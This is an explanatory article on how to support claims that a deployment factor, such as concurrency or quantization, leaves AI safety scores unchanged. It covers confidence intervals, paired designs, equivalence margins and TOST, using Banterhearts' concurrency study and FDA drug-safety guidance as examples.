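# Showing that a factor has no effect on AI safety scores: slopes, confidence intervals and equivalence tests

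## What "no significant difference" shows

In a safety evaluation, researchers give a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, a fixed set of prompts and count how often it behaves safely. Some prompts are requests for help with something harmful, and the safe response is to refuse. Others test whether the model repeats popular falsehoods or relies on stereotypes. The *safety score* is the share of prompts on which the model behaves safely under the study's scoring rule. If all the prompts are harmful requests, the score is the refusal rate.

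Researchers often use these scores to ask whether some *factor* in the way people run a model changes how safely it behaves. The factor might be the number of copies working at once, or quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The values a factor takes in a study are its *levels*. Some factors clearly matter. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested quantized versions of six models and found nine combinations of model and storage format in which the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points (pp, the difference between two percentages) while a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved. In other studies, the scores hardly move. Whether such scores show that the factor has no effect on safety depends on how far they could be from the true values. This matters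 because an operator who believes the factor has no effect will stop testing for it.

### How precise a safety score is

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts. Its score is 90%, but another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The true score is the one the model would get over the whole pool, and the *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and that true value that comes from chance in the sample. For a proportion p measured on n prompts, the formula is

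SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.90 and n = 100, this gives 0.03, or 3 pp. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would score 90% on these 100 prompts every time, but the standard error would still be 3 pp, because it measures how much the score would vary across different samples of prompts.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 84% to 96%. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value, though any particular one may miss it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read statistical results, found that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance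 tests, though many are still too certain that the interval contains the true value.

### Ninety refusals against eighty-six

Now suppose that the researchers change the factor, draw a fresh 100 prompts, and the model refuses 86 of them. The score has dropped by 4 pp. When two scores come from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference combines the two individual ones:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

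The two estimates have standard errors of 3.0 and 3.5 pp, so their difference has a standard error of about 4.6 pp and a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +5 pp.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. Here it is about 0.38. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. For this test, that happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. This interval includes zero, so a paper would report no significant difference between the two conditions.

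That description is accurate but weak. At the bad end of the interval, the true refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 77%, so the model complies with 23% of harmful requests instead of 10%, which few people would call harmless. The interval is centred on −4 pp, so a true fall of 8 pp fits these results as well as no change does. A researcher who writes "the factor had no effect" has picked one value from a wide range, and it is not the best supported one.

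Whether this drop is significant depends heavily on the sample size. If the same two rates, 90% and 86%, had come from 1,000 prompts each, the interval would run from −6.8 to −1.2 pp and the p-value would be about 0.006, so the same 4-point drop would be significant.

Medical statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, since usually the trial has shown only an absence of evidence of a difference. One of their examples is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. It had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800, and it had a 5% chance of reaching significance even if the difference that its designers thought worthwhile was real. The investigators declared the treatments equally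 effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The same note gives a second example. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the non-significant trials meant that doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of the main drug.

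The warning has not had much effect, at least in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. These figures don't cover AI safety evaluations, but the temptation to make the same mistake exists there too, and is perhaps stronger when a finding of "no effect" would let a deployment go ahead.

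### Running the same prompts twice

The example above used an *unpaired design*, with separate prompts in the two conditions. An evaluator can usually use a *paired design* instead, testing the model on the same 100 prompts at every level of the factor and comparing the results prompt by prompt. This removes the part of the noise that comes from one set of prompts happening to be harder than the other.

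To analyse paired data, researchers subtract the two scores prompt by prompt and compute the standard error from those differences. Take 90 and 86 refusals again, this time on the same 100 prompts. Suppose that seven prompts went from refusal to compliance and three went the other way, with the remaining 90 unchanged. The standard error is then 3.2 pp and the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +2 pp, noticeably narrower than before. If instead twelve prompts had gone one way and eight the other, the totals would still be 90 and 86, but the interval would be almost as wide as in the unpaired case. Miller gives the general relation, in which r is the correlation between the two sets of scores across prompts:

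SE (paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2·r·SE₁·SE₂)

The more the two conditions agree on which prompts the model handles safely, the larger r is and the more precise the comparison. Scores on the same questions nearly always correlate positively, so Miller calls the gain in precision "free" and recommends the paired analysis wherever it is feasible. Because the paired interval depends on r, a reader cannot calculate it from the two averages alone and needs the results for each prompt, or at least a count of how many changed in each direction.

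### Four possible outcomes

Even a more precise study cannot show that an effect is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, calls this statistically impossible. However narrow the confidence interval is, it contains values other than zero. But a study can reject effects large enough to matter. To do that, researchers need to set a *margin*, the smallest effect that would matter, before seeing the data.

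Once a margin is set, two conditions can be tested for both difference and equivalence. They are statistically different if the 95% interval excludes zero, and statistically equivalent if the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margin. (The 90% comes from the standard equivalence test, TOST, which consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) A comparison can meet both criteria, either one alone, or neither. The table shows four invented comparisons, each unpaired and with a margin of 3 pp in either direction.

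| Safe responses, before and after | Change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 and 1,790 of 2,000 | −0.5 pp | −2.4 to +1.4 | −2.1 to +1.1 | Equivalent |
| 900 and 860 of 1,000 | −4 pp | −6.8 to −1.2 | −6.4 to −1.6 | Different |
| 9,000 and 8,900 of 10,000 | −1 pp | −1.8 to −0.2 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Both |
| 90 and 86 of 100 | −4 pp | −13.0 to +5.0 | −11.5 to +3.5 | Undecided |

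A paper that reported only significance tests would report "no significant difference" for both the comparison on 2,000 prompts and the one on 100 prompts, even though the larger study excludes any change of 3 pp or more and the smaller one excludes very little. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) base their main argument for equivalence testing on this problem. A non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because there is one but the data are too few or too variable to reveal it, and the p-value does not distinguish between the two cases.

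In the comparison on 10,000 prompts, a reader could make the opposite mistake and assume that a significant difference is large enough to matter. The fall of 1 pp is significant, so the factor very probably has an effect, but the whole interval lies inside the margin, so the effect is too small to matter by the researchers' standard. The fall from 900 to 860 is almost certainly real, but its interval extends to both sides of −3 pp, so we can't tell from these data whether it is large enough to matter.

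The chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, in Lakens's open textbook, shows that sample size can change which of these outcomes an observed difference produces. In its example, two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and with an equivalence margin of half a point the result is undecided. With the same means and spread but 200 people in each group, the difference is both significant and equivalent.

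### A study with flat scores

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 135* (2026), a real evaluation whose scores hardly moved, tests whether a model becomes less safe when several agents use it at once. An agent here is a program that sends the model a prompt, waits for the full answer, and then sends the next prompt. The report, dated 7 March 2026, is self-published on the project's website and lists its author only as "Research Team". The site's front page, Kadadekar's *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints*, describes the whole programme as the independent work of Sahil Kadadekar, who also wrote the quantization paper.

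The study covers three small models: Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion. All three ran at the same level of quantization, on one laptop graphics processor (GPU), with 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents. Each agent worked through the full set of prompts in its own shuffled order. For every model, 468 of those prompts measure safety:

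- AdvBench, 100 harmful requests
- TruthfulQA, 50 questions that invite common misconceptions
- BBQ, 198 questions about social bias
- a jailbreak set of 120 prompts, which tests whether refusals hold up under attempts to get round them

Another 400 prompts measure general ability, as a control.

With eight agents, every prompt produces eight answers. Banterhearts averaged these into one score per prompt before doing any statistics, so each model has 468 safety scores at every level. Averaging was the right choice because eight answers from one model to one prompt are nearly copies. Counting them as separate observations would have made the sample look eight times larger than it was and the confidence intervals far too narrow. The design is also paired, because the same 468 prompts are used at every level.

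The report describes its TruthfulQA scorer as marking answers correct or incorrect, but the smaller Llama model with a single agent scores 57.0% on 50 questions, which is 28.5 correct answers, so the scorer must award some half points. The simple formula for the standard error assumes scores of 0 or 1. Miller notes that it tends to overestimate the error when scores are fractional, so it is slightly conservative here.

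These are the mean safety scores, with every prompt counting equally:

| Model | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.36% | 85.47% | 85.68% | 85.48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.13% | 79.97% | 80.13% | 79.98% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.94% | 84.94% | 85.04% | 85.02% |

The largest gap within any model is 0.32 pp, between one and four agents for the smaller Llama. The standard error of a single score for that model is about 1.6 pp, five times the gap. Pairing the answers makes the standard error of the difference between two scores much smaller. For the step from one agent to two, Banterhearts reports a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 0.24, which implies a paired standard error of roughly 0.5 pp, compared with 2.3 pp if the two sets of answers were treated as unrelated samples.

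There was also good reason to expect flat scores. The models ran on Ollama, a program for running language models locally, which according to the report handles requests on a single GPU one at a time. Extra agents lengthen the queue but don't change how each request is computed. The average wait with eight agents was 3.1 to 6.3 times the wait with one. The report predicted no effect on safety for this reason, and it warns against applying the result to software that processes requests together or to models larger than those tested.

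Banterhearts concludes, "Concurrency has zero detectable effect on safety." Its summary table lists the claim that concurrency degrades safety as "Refuted", and it advises operators that they can add agents on Ollama freely, though answers will be slower. It bases this on equivalence tests with a margin of 3 pp as well as on non-significant results. Still, "refuted" is a much stronger claim than "zero detectable effect". A study too small to detect anything would also find zero detectable effect, but refuting the claim requires evidence that rules out any loss of safety large enough to matter.

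Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), a synthesis published a day later, repeats the stronger reading, listing "concurrency invariance" among its subjects. Kadadekar's *Papers*, the project's list of publications, is less categorical. It describes a synthesis paper in preparation that attributes to concurrency 2% of the total loss of safety from faster inference.

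## Choosing how small an effect counts as none

Whether Banterhearts refuted the claim that concurrency degrades safety depends on how large a loss counts as degradation. Its equivalence tests set this margin at 3 pp. The margin could not have been zero, because the number of prompts a study needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, and no number is enough for a margin of zero. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates the number needed for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, assuming that a compressed model and its original are equally accurate overall but differ in outcome on 14% of the questions, a typical figure. An evaluator needs 962 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the models' accuracy differs by less than 3 pp. A margin of 2 pp takes 2,164 questions and a margin of 1 pp takes 8,656. By the same formula, 0.1 pp would take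 about 866,000 and 0.01 pp about 87 million.

"No effect" always means "an effect smaller than some margin", and the same data can support that claim at one margin but not at another. In the invented comparison of 1,800 and 1,790 safe responses out of 2,000, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to +1.1 pp. The two conditions are equivalent with a margin of 3 pp, but the result is undecided with a margin of 2 pp, so "equivalent" means very little unless the margin is stated.

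### What a margin of 3 points allows

In the concurrency study, Qwen 2.5 3B refused 96% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and Llama 3.2 3B refused 54%. If each refusal rate fell by 3 pp, both models would give the same number of extra harmful answers, but the relative increase would be much larger for Qwen. Qwen would comply with 7% of harmful requests instead of 4%, which is 75% more. Llama would comply with 49% instead of 46%, which is about 7% more.

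Multiplying a margin by the number of harmful requests the model receives gives the number of extra harmful answers that the margin would allow. At 3 pp, a million harmful requests would produce 30,000 extra harmful answers. Most real traffic is harmless, so the table also shows the figure for a million requests of all kinds, assuming an invented rate of one harmful request in 1,000.

| Margin | Extra failures per million harmful requests | Extra failures per million requests, 1 in 1,000 harmful | Rise in compliance from 4% | Rise in compliance from 46% |
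|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 10,000 | 10 | 25% | 2% |
| 2 pp | 20,000 | 20 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 pp | 30,000 | 30 | 75% | 7% |
| 5 pp | 50,000 | 50 | 125% | 11% |

An operator can also start from the number of extra harmful answers it could accept and work out the margin from that. If it receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and could accept ten extra harmful answers a day, it needs a margin of 1 pp. Whether ten is acceptable depends on what the answers contain, since instructions for picking a lock and instructions for making a nerve agent each count as one failure. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the harmful requests that real users send, which is often doubtful.

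A large drop on one benchmark could also fall within 3 pp, because Banterhearts applied the margin to the average over all 468 safety prompts. If Qwen had complied with 14 more of the 100 AdvBench requests and changed nowhere else, its AdvBench refusal rate would have fallen from 96% to 82%, but its overall safety score would have fallen by slightly less than 3 pp (14 of 468). Qwen's AdvBench refusal rate was in fact 96% at every level. Evaluators who set a margin on a combined score probably need separate margins for the parts they care about most.

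### Points or ratios, one side or two

A margin can limit the ratio of failure rates instead of the difference. If evaluators allow harmful compliance to rise by at most 30% of its starting value, Qwen's rate could go from 4% to 5.2% (1.2 pp) and Llama's from 46% to almost 60% (nearly 14 pp). A ratio margin therefore allows only a small change in models that rarely fail, but a very large one in models that often do. A margin in percentage points is better for an operator who wants to limit the total number of harmful answers. A ratio suits the claim that a factor leaves a model's safeguards about as effective as before.

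The ratio has to compare failure rates. If a model's refusal rate falls from 96% to 93%, it keeps 97% of its original score, but its harmful compliance rises from 4% to 7%, a 75% increase. According to Singh, developers of compressed models often advertise "99.x% recovery" of the original score. A model that kept exactly 99% of a 96% refusal rate would comply with about 24% more harmful requests than before.

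*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) compared how often AI agents working as a team asserted wrong values with and without broadcasting to one another. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −4.1 to −0.05 points, inside a margin of 5 points, so the two conditions are equivalent on the absolute scale. In relative terms, the rate was 17% lower with broadcasting, and the 95% interval ran from 34% lower to no change, so broadcasting may have removed up to a third of the errors.

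Evaluators also need to decide whether the margin should apply in both directions. An operator who wants to add agents only needs to rule out a fall in safety, which a non-inferiority test does. *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression* (Campbell, 2022) describes this test as an equivalence test with one of its two limits removed. Banterhearts also recommends running safety tests with eight parallel workers to save time. That use needs both limits, because a score 4 pp too high would mislead the evaluator as much as one 4 pp too low. The two limits don't have to be symmetrical, and for a factor with many levels they can apply to the change per added unit.

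### The FDA's limits for diabetes drugs

Drug regulators have had to set margins of this kind in public. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug. They found that patients who took it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98% higher. Companies had been winning approval for diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar, usually in trials too small and short to reveal much about heart attacks. In December 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how to rule out such a risk.

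The guidance used the risk ratio, which is the rate of major cardiovascular events (such as heart attacks and strokes) with the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. What mattered was the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

- At 1.8 or above, the evidence did not support approval, and the company needed a further large safety trial.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits justified that, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to get below 1.3.
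- Below 1.3, the company would generally not need another trial.

The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end stayed under 1.8.

Having two limits makes sense because the stricter one requires a much larger trial. If a drug truly has no effect and the two groups are equal in size, a trial needs about 120 cardiovascular events for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8, and about 610 to exclude 1.3. Companies could meet the looser limit before approval and leave the stricter one to a larger trial afterward. The 3 pp margin for Qwen is lax by these standards. A rise in harmful compliance from 4% to 7% is a ratio of 1.75, just under the limit for provisional approval and far above the final one.

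In 2013 one of the company-run trials, with about 16,500 patients, put the ratio for saxagliptin at 1.00, with an upper limit of 1.12, which easily met the standard. The same trial found a 27% higher rate of hospital admission for heart failure, which was not part of the main outcome. A combined safety score has the same weakness, because the margin applies only to the total. Later trials found that some newer drugs, including empagliflozin and liraglutide, reduced cardiovascular events. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance, noting that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of the heart attacks and strokes it was concerned about. Its proposed replacement dropped the two limits and asked for a minimum amount of safety data from a broader range of patients.

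### Margins that come from the data

The FDA fixed its limits before the companies ran their trials. Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the interval can always pass the equivalence test by setting the margin just beyond the interval's far end. Even the invented comparison of 90 and 86 refusals out of 100 would pass with a margin of 12 pp.

A margin can also depend on the data through its unit. Researchers often state margins in standard deviations, which is convenient for scales without natural units, and Lakens's primer allowed them to use the standard deviation observed in the sample. Campbell argues that this makes the test invalid, because a hypothesis has to be about the unknown true values, and "the difference is at least half the observed standard deviation" is a different hypothesis in every sample. Campbell proposes testing the standardized difference, which is the true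 difference divided by the true standard deviation, against a fixed margin such as 0.5. This test allows for the uncertainty in both quantities. Campbell concedes that the two versions may differ little in practice. In simulations, the invalid version wrongly declared equivalence more often than its nominal error rate when samples were large, and was slightly less efficient when they were small.

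A more practical objection for safety scores is that a margin set in standard deviations can be looser for the less safe model. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.196 for Qwen at 96% refusal and 0.498 for Llama at 54%. A margin of a tenth of a standard deviation would therefore be about 2 pp for Qwen and 5 pp for Llama, which already complies with nearly half of harmful requests.

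Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report their null results without a margin. They studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over grading research proposals, and whether giving both versions the same facts brings their scores closer together. The facts changed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to +0.158, and they report that they can exclude effects of 0.143 or larger. This is the upper end of the 90% interval, since the published interval implies a standard error of 0.0503, and 0.060 + 1.645 × 0.0503 is 0.143.

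They call such limits *exclusion bounds*, a good name because it presents 0.143 as a result rather than a standard the study met. Readers still have to decide whether a shift of 0.143 standard deviations is small enough to ignore, which is hard because the size of a standard deviation can change. When the authors reworded the prompt for one of their judges, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, so the same bound would cover a raw shift about 1.7 times as large.

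Exclusion bounds are also easy to calculate for Banterhearts, which published the difference and t statistic for each step between neighbouring levels. In eight of the nine steps, the bound is between 0.2 and 0.9 pp, so all eight would have passed with a margin of 1 pp. In the ninth, the two averages are identical, and the standard error cannot be recovered from a t statistic of zero. If Banterhearts had argued for a 1 pp margin in advance, it could have made a much stronger claim from the same data. Choosing 1 pp now, because we know it passes, would be fitting the margin to the result.

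### The reasons that AI studies give

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate how far the answers of ten models strayed from expert reference answers. Eight models scored within 3 points of one another, and the researchers tested those eight for equivalence with a margin of 5 pp. They justified the margin by saying that the other two models were better by 30 to 48 pp across subject areas, which makes 5 pp about a tenth of that gap. This shows that 5 pp is small compared with another effect, but a difference of that size could still be important. The justification also depends on the study's own results, since the same reasoning would have given a margin of 1 pp if the gap had been 10 pp. In one of the six subject areas, the gap was in fact only 19 pp.

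Banterhearts gives no reason for its 3 pp margin. A later report in the series, Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), uses the same margin to test for "practical interchangeability", but its findings suggest that 3 pp is too wide. It studied batching, in which a server processes several prompts together. Across 1,605 comparisons on safety prompts, 16 answers changed from refusal to compliance and six changed the other way. The net loss was ten refusals, or 0.6 pp, on prompts chosen partly because their outcomes were unstable. The report treats this as a safety problem and recommends that operators test at the batch sizes they plan to use. If a loss of 0.6 pp deserves a warning, the margin should be smaller than 3 pp.

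*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of software that wraps a model in extra steps, set its margin at 2 percentage points in a public registration before data collection. Kadadekar uses bands of a few points as "practical deployment tolerances" and advises readers who need a certified equivalence claim to run a formal test on the case that concerns them.

Equivalence claims are often made without a numerical margin. Without one, no result could contradict a claim of "negligible degradation". In August 2026, Singh published a preregistered audit of 17 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, drawn from research papers, model documentation and vendors' documentation. One claim was ineligible. None of the other 16 stated a numerical margin in advance or released question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim, and five reported too little for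 any numerical assessment. Singh does not call any of the claims false. The 16 sources cannot represent the whole field, and they concern compression in general rather than safety.

### Whether margins are arbitrary

Choosing the margin is a real difficulty, and a sceptic could object that a number picked by the researchers is hardly better than no number. Campbell notes that statisticians regard justifying the margin as one of the hardest parts of equivalence testing, and that the people affected often disagree about it. Researchers also have an incentive to choose a wide margin, because halving it takes four times as many prompts.

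Leaving the margin out does not avoid the choice. An operator who reads "no significant difference" and stops testing has accepted any loss inside the confidence interval, usually without knowing how large it could be. The range of defensible margins is also often fairly narrow. Few people would defend a margin of 20 percentage points for the refusal of harmful requests, so the disagreement is mostly over whether to use 1, 2 or 3.

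Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, addresses the worry that researchers chose the margin to fit the result, but it doesn't make the margin sensible. With a preregistered margin of 3 percentage points, a rise of up to 75% in Qwen's harmful compliance could still count as no effect.

Reporting results at several margins helps readers who would have chosen a different one. Aledhari and colleagues found that all 28 pairs among their eight models passed at 5 pp and 24 passed at 3 pp. (These counts are hard to reconcile with the test they describe, which treats the two models' scores as independent samples. Judging by the published intervals, even two models with identical averages would fail that test at 3 pp, so they may have paired the scores by question.) *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* gives the smallest margin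 at which each comparison passes, which is 4.1 points for the main comparison and 9.4 points for software tasks, where there were few data. A reader who would accept at most 5 points can see that the main comparison passes and the software tasks do not.

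## Testing for equivalence

Once researchers have chosen a margin, they can test whether their data rule out effects that large. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from the regulation of generic drugs. A company that copies a drug has to show that its version delivers about the same amount into the blood as the original. The FDA accepts that claim if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the average amounts lies between 80% and 125%.

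Drug companies used to test for equivalence with an ordinary significance test. They claimed equivalence if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80%, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference were as large as the margin. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) that this rule can favor a less precise study. In one example, the margin is 20 units and the study has about 12 subjects. If the observed difference is 10 units with a standard error of 6, the two drugs count as equivalent. If the standard error is only 2, they don't, because the same difference is now significant. TOST gives the opposite answer in both cases.

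### Reversing the null hypothesis

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the true change is zero, and the data can only count against it. An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the true change is at least as large as the margin. If Δ is the true change and M the margin, the hypotheses are

H₀: Δ ≤ −M or Δ ≥ +M

H₁: −M < Δ < +M

The researchers now have to produce evidence that any effect is too small to matter, which is harder with a small or noisy study. Failing the test does not show that the effect is large. Schuirmann says explicitly that a failed test leaves the question open, and a later study of the same two products could still establish equivalence.

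The null hypothesis has two parts, so TOST tests each one. Let D be the observed change and SE its standard error. The lower test checks whether the data rule out a fall of M or more, and the upper test does the same for a rise:

lower test: t = (D + M)/SE

upper test: t = (M − D)/SE

Each statistic is the distance from the observed change to one of the limits, measured in standard errors. At the 5% level, a test rejects its part of the null hypothesis if the statistic is at least 1.645 (slightly more in small samples). Researchers can claim equivalence if both tests reject, and they report the larger of the two p-values.

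A result passes TOST at the 5% level exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies within the range from −M to +M. The lower test rejects when D − 1.645 × SE is at or above −M, and the upper test rejects when D + 1.645 × SE is at or below +M. Those two expressions are the ends of the 90% interval, which leaves out 5% on each side.

The method spread slowly outside medicine. In a 2016 blog post that introduced TOST to psychologists, Lakens wrote that he had first heard of equivalence testing nine days earlier.

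### Why neither test needs a correction

Researchers who run two tests usually need a stricter significance level for each. If a researcher claims a discovery when either of two independent tests is significant at 5%, the chance of a false claim is nearly 10%. TOST runs both of its tests at the full 5%, which can seem too lenient.

The chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most 5%, even with two tests at the 5% level, because both have to reject. Suppose the true change is a fall of exactly 3 pp and the margin is 3 pp, so a claim of equivalence would be wrong. The lower test rejects 5% of the time, and requiring the upper test to reject as well can only make the mistake rarer. The same argument applies to a rise of 3 pp, and for larger changes the error rate is lower still.

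Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is the union of two possibilities, and researchers reject it only where the two rejection regions intersect. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) gives the general treatment. In a 2014 blog exchange, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's “Blood Simple”*, Berger contrasts the intersection-union test with the union-intersection method, in which, unlike in the former, the combined error rate exceeds the rate of the individual tests.

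Berger and Hsu also warn that not every 90% interval is valid for testing equivalence. The usual interval matches TOST because it leaves out 5% at each end. With an interval that left out 1% at the bottom and 9% at the top, researchers would wrongly claim equivalence up to 9% of the time. This can matter for refusal rates close to 100%, where simple formulas often give unequal tails. Calculating a separate one-sided 95% limit for each direction avoids the problem.

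### One agent against two

In the concurrency study, the safety score of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 0.16 pp when the number of agents went from one to two, and Banterhearts reports a t statistic of −0.83. Dividing the change by t gives a standard error of about 0.19 pp. With a margin of 3 pp, the two test statistics are

lower test: (−0.16 + 3)/0.193 = 14.7

upper test: (3 + 0.16)/0.193 = 16.4

Both test statistics are far above the critical value of 1.645. The 90% interval runs from −0.48 to +0.16 pp, so the comparison would have passed with any margin above about half a percentage point.

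The result depends almost entirely on the paired design. If Banterhearts had used 468 prompts with one agent and a different 468 with two, and had obtained the same averages, the standard error of the difference would have been 2.6 pp. The 90% interval would have been the observed change ±4.3 pp, or −4.5 to +4.1 pp. Even two identical averages would have failed, because ±4.3 pp does not fit inside ±3 pp. With a 3 pp margin, a result can pass TOST only if the standard error is below about 1.8 pp.

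The implied correlation between the paired scores is 0.995, and an unpaired study would need about 85,000 prompts per level to be as precise.

The t test assumes that the average change is roughly normally distributed. That assumption is safest when many prompts change score, and here very few did. The whole net loss came from TruthfulQA, where the total score fell by three quarters of a point over 50 questions. If each answer earns 0, half a point or 1, the published figures are possible only if between four and 13 of the 468 prompts changed score and none went all the way from safe to unsafe. The ends of the confidence interval are therefore approximate, but the result still clearly passes the equivalence test, because a fall of 3 pp would have required a total loss of 14 points.

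### Significant and equivalent at once

A result can be both significant and equivalent, because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The invented comparison on 10,000 prompts is an example. With a standard error of 0.19 pp, Llama's change would have been significant if it were larger than about 0.4 pp, and equivalent if it were smaller than about 2.7 pp. Any observed fall between those two values would have been a real loss of safety that was smaller than the margin.

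Llama's step from four agents to eight came close to being both significant and equivalent. The score fell by 0.15 pp (t = −1.64, p = 0.10), with a 90% interval from −0.30 pp to almost exactly zero. If the standard error had been a fifth smaller, the p-value would have been about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Banterhearts would still not have called the decline significant, because it used a stricter threshold to allow for running several tests. When a result is both significant and equivalent, the report should include both findings, so that readers know the loss is probably real but are not alarmed by it.

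This combination becomes more common as evaluations grow, because most factors have at least a small effect and a large enough sample will detect it. *REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who thought that an effect of exactly zero could exist only "in the bowels of a computer processor". Adding agents to Ollama's queue may be a rare case of a factor with exactly zero effect.

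### Ruling out only a loss

A non-inferiority test uses only the lower test. Its null hypothesis is that the score has fallen by M or more, and researchers reject it if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −M. Llama passes with the same statistic, 14.7.

The choice between an equivalence test and a non-inferiority test matters when a factor improves the score. If adding a safety instruction raised a model's score by 4 pp, with a 90% interval from +2.5 to +5.5, the change would fail an equivalence test at 3 pp but easily pass a non-inferiority test. An operator deciding whether to deploy the instruction would want the non-inferiority result. A non-inferiority test also needs somewhat fewer prompts. Researchers have to choose it before seeing the data, because otherwise they could drop whichever limit the result had crossed.

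However, the score can rise even when the model becomes less useful. A model that starts refusing every request gets a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts, and a non-inferiority test on that rate would not detect the problem. An operator who relies on such a test needs a separate test on harmless requests.

Readers should also check the test's significance level. The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs used the upper end of a 95% interval, which makes it a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level, stricter than the 5% level in TOST.

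### Other methods on the same data

Researchers who want to support a claim of no effect have several alternatives to TOST, and some of them give quite different answers.

A Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to their probability under another. *Bayesian t tests for accepting and rejecting the null hypothesis* (Rouder and colleagues, 2009) presents a version for t tests. It compares the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero with an alternative that spreads the effect over a range of values centred on zero. The researcher chooses the width of that range. With a common default width, Llama's data are about 14 times as probable if the effect is zero as they are under the alternative, which most users of the method would call strong evidence for no effect.

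The unpaired version of the data also gives a Bayes factor of about 14, even though its interval is 13 times as wide. The default width of the alternative hypothesis is a multiple of the standard deviation, which is 4 pp for the paired changes and 40 pp for the unpaired scores. Half the weight of the alternative is therefore on changes larger than 3 pp in the paired analysis and larger than 28 pp in the unpaired analysis. The unpaired data are strong evidence against a change as large as 28 pp, but a change that large was not a concern. Lakens complained in the 2016 post that the default settings suit only fields that study very large effects. If the alternative for the paired data is instead scaled to changes of around 0.4 pp, the Bayes factor drops from 14 to about 2.4.

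A Bayes factor can also use the margin. The *interval Bayes factor* compares the hypothesis that the change is inside the margin with the hypothesis that it is outside.

John Kruschke's *region of practical equivalence* is closer to TOST. The researcher combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes what values were plausible beforehand, and calculates the range of most plausible values that has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The researcher accepts equivalence if this range is entirely inside the margin, rejects it if the range is entirely outside, and otherwise leaves the question undecided. With a flat prior, the range is almost identical to the ordinary 95% confidence interval, so the method is slightly stricter than TOST.

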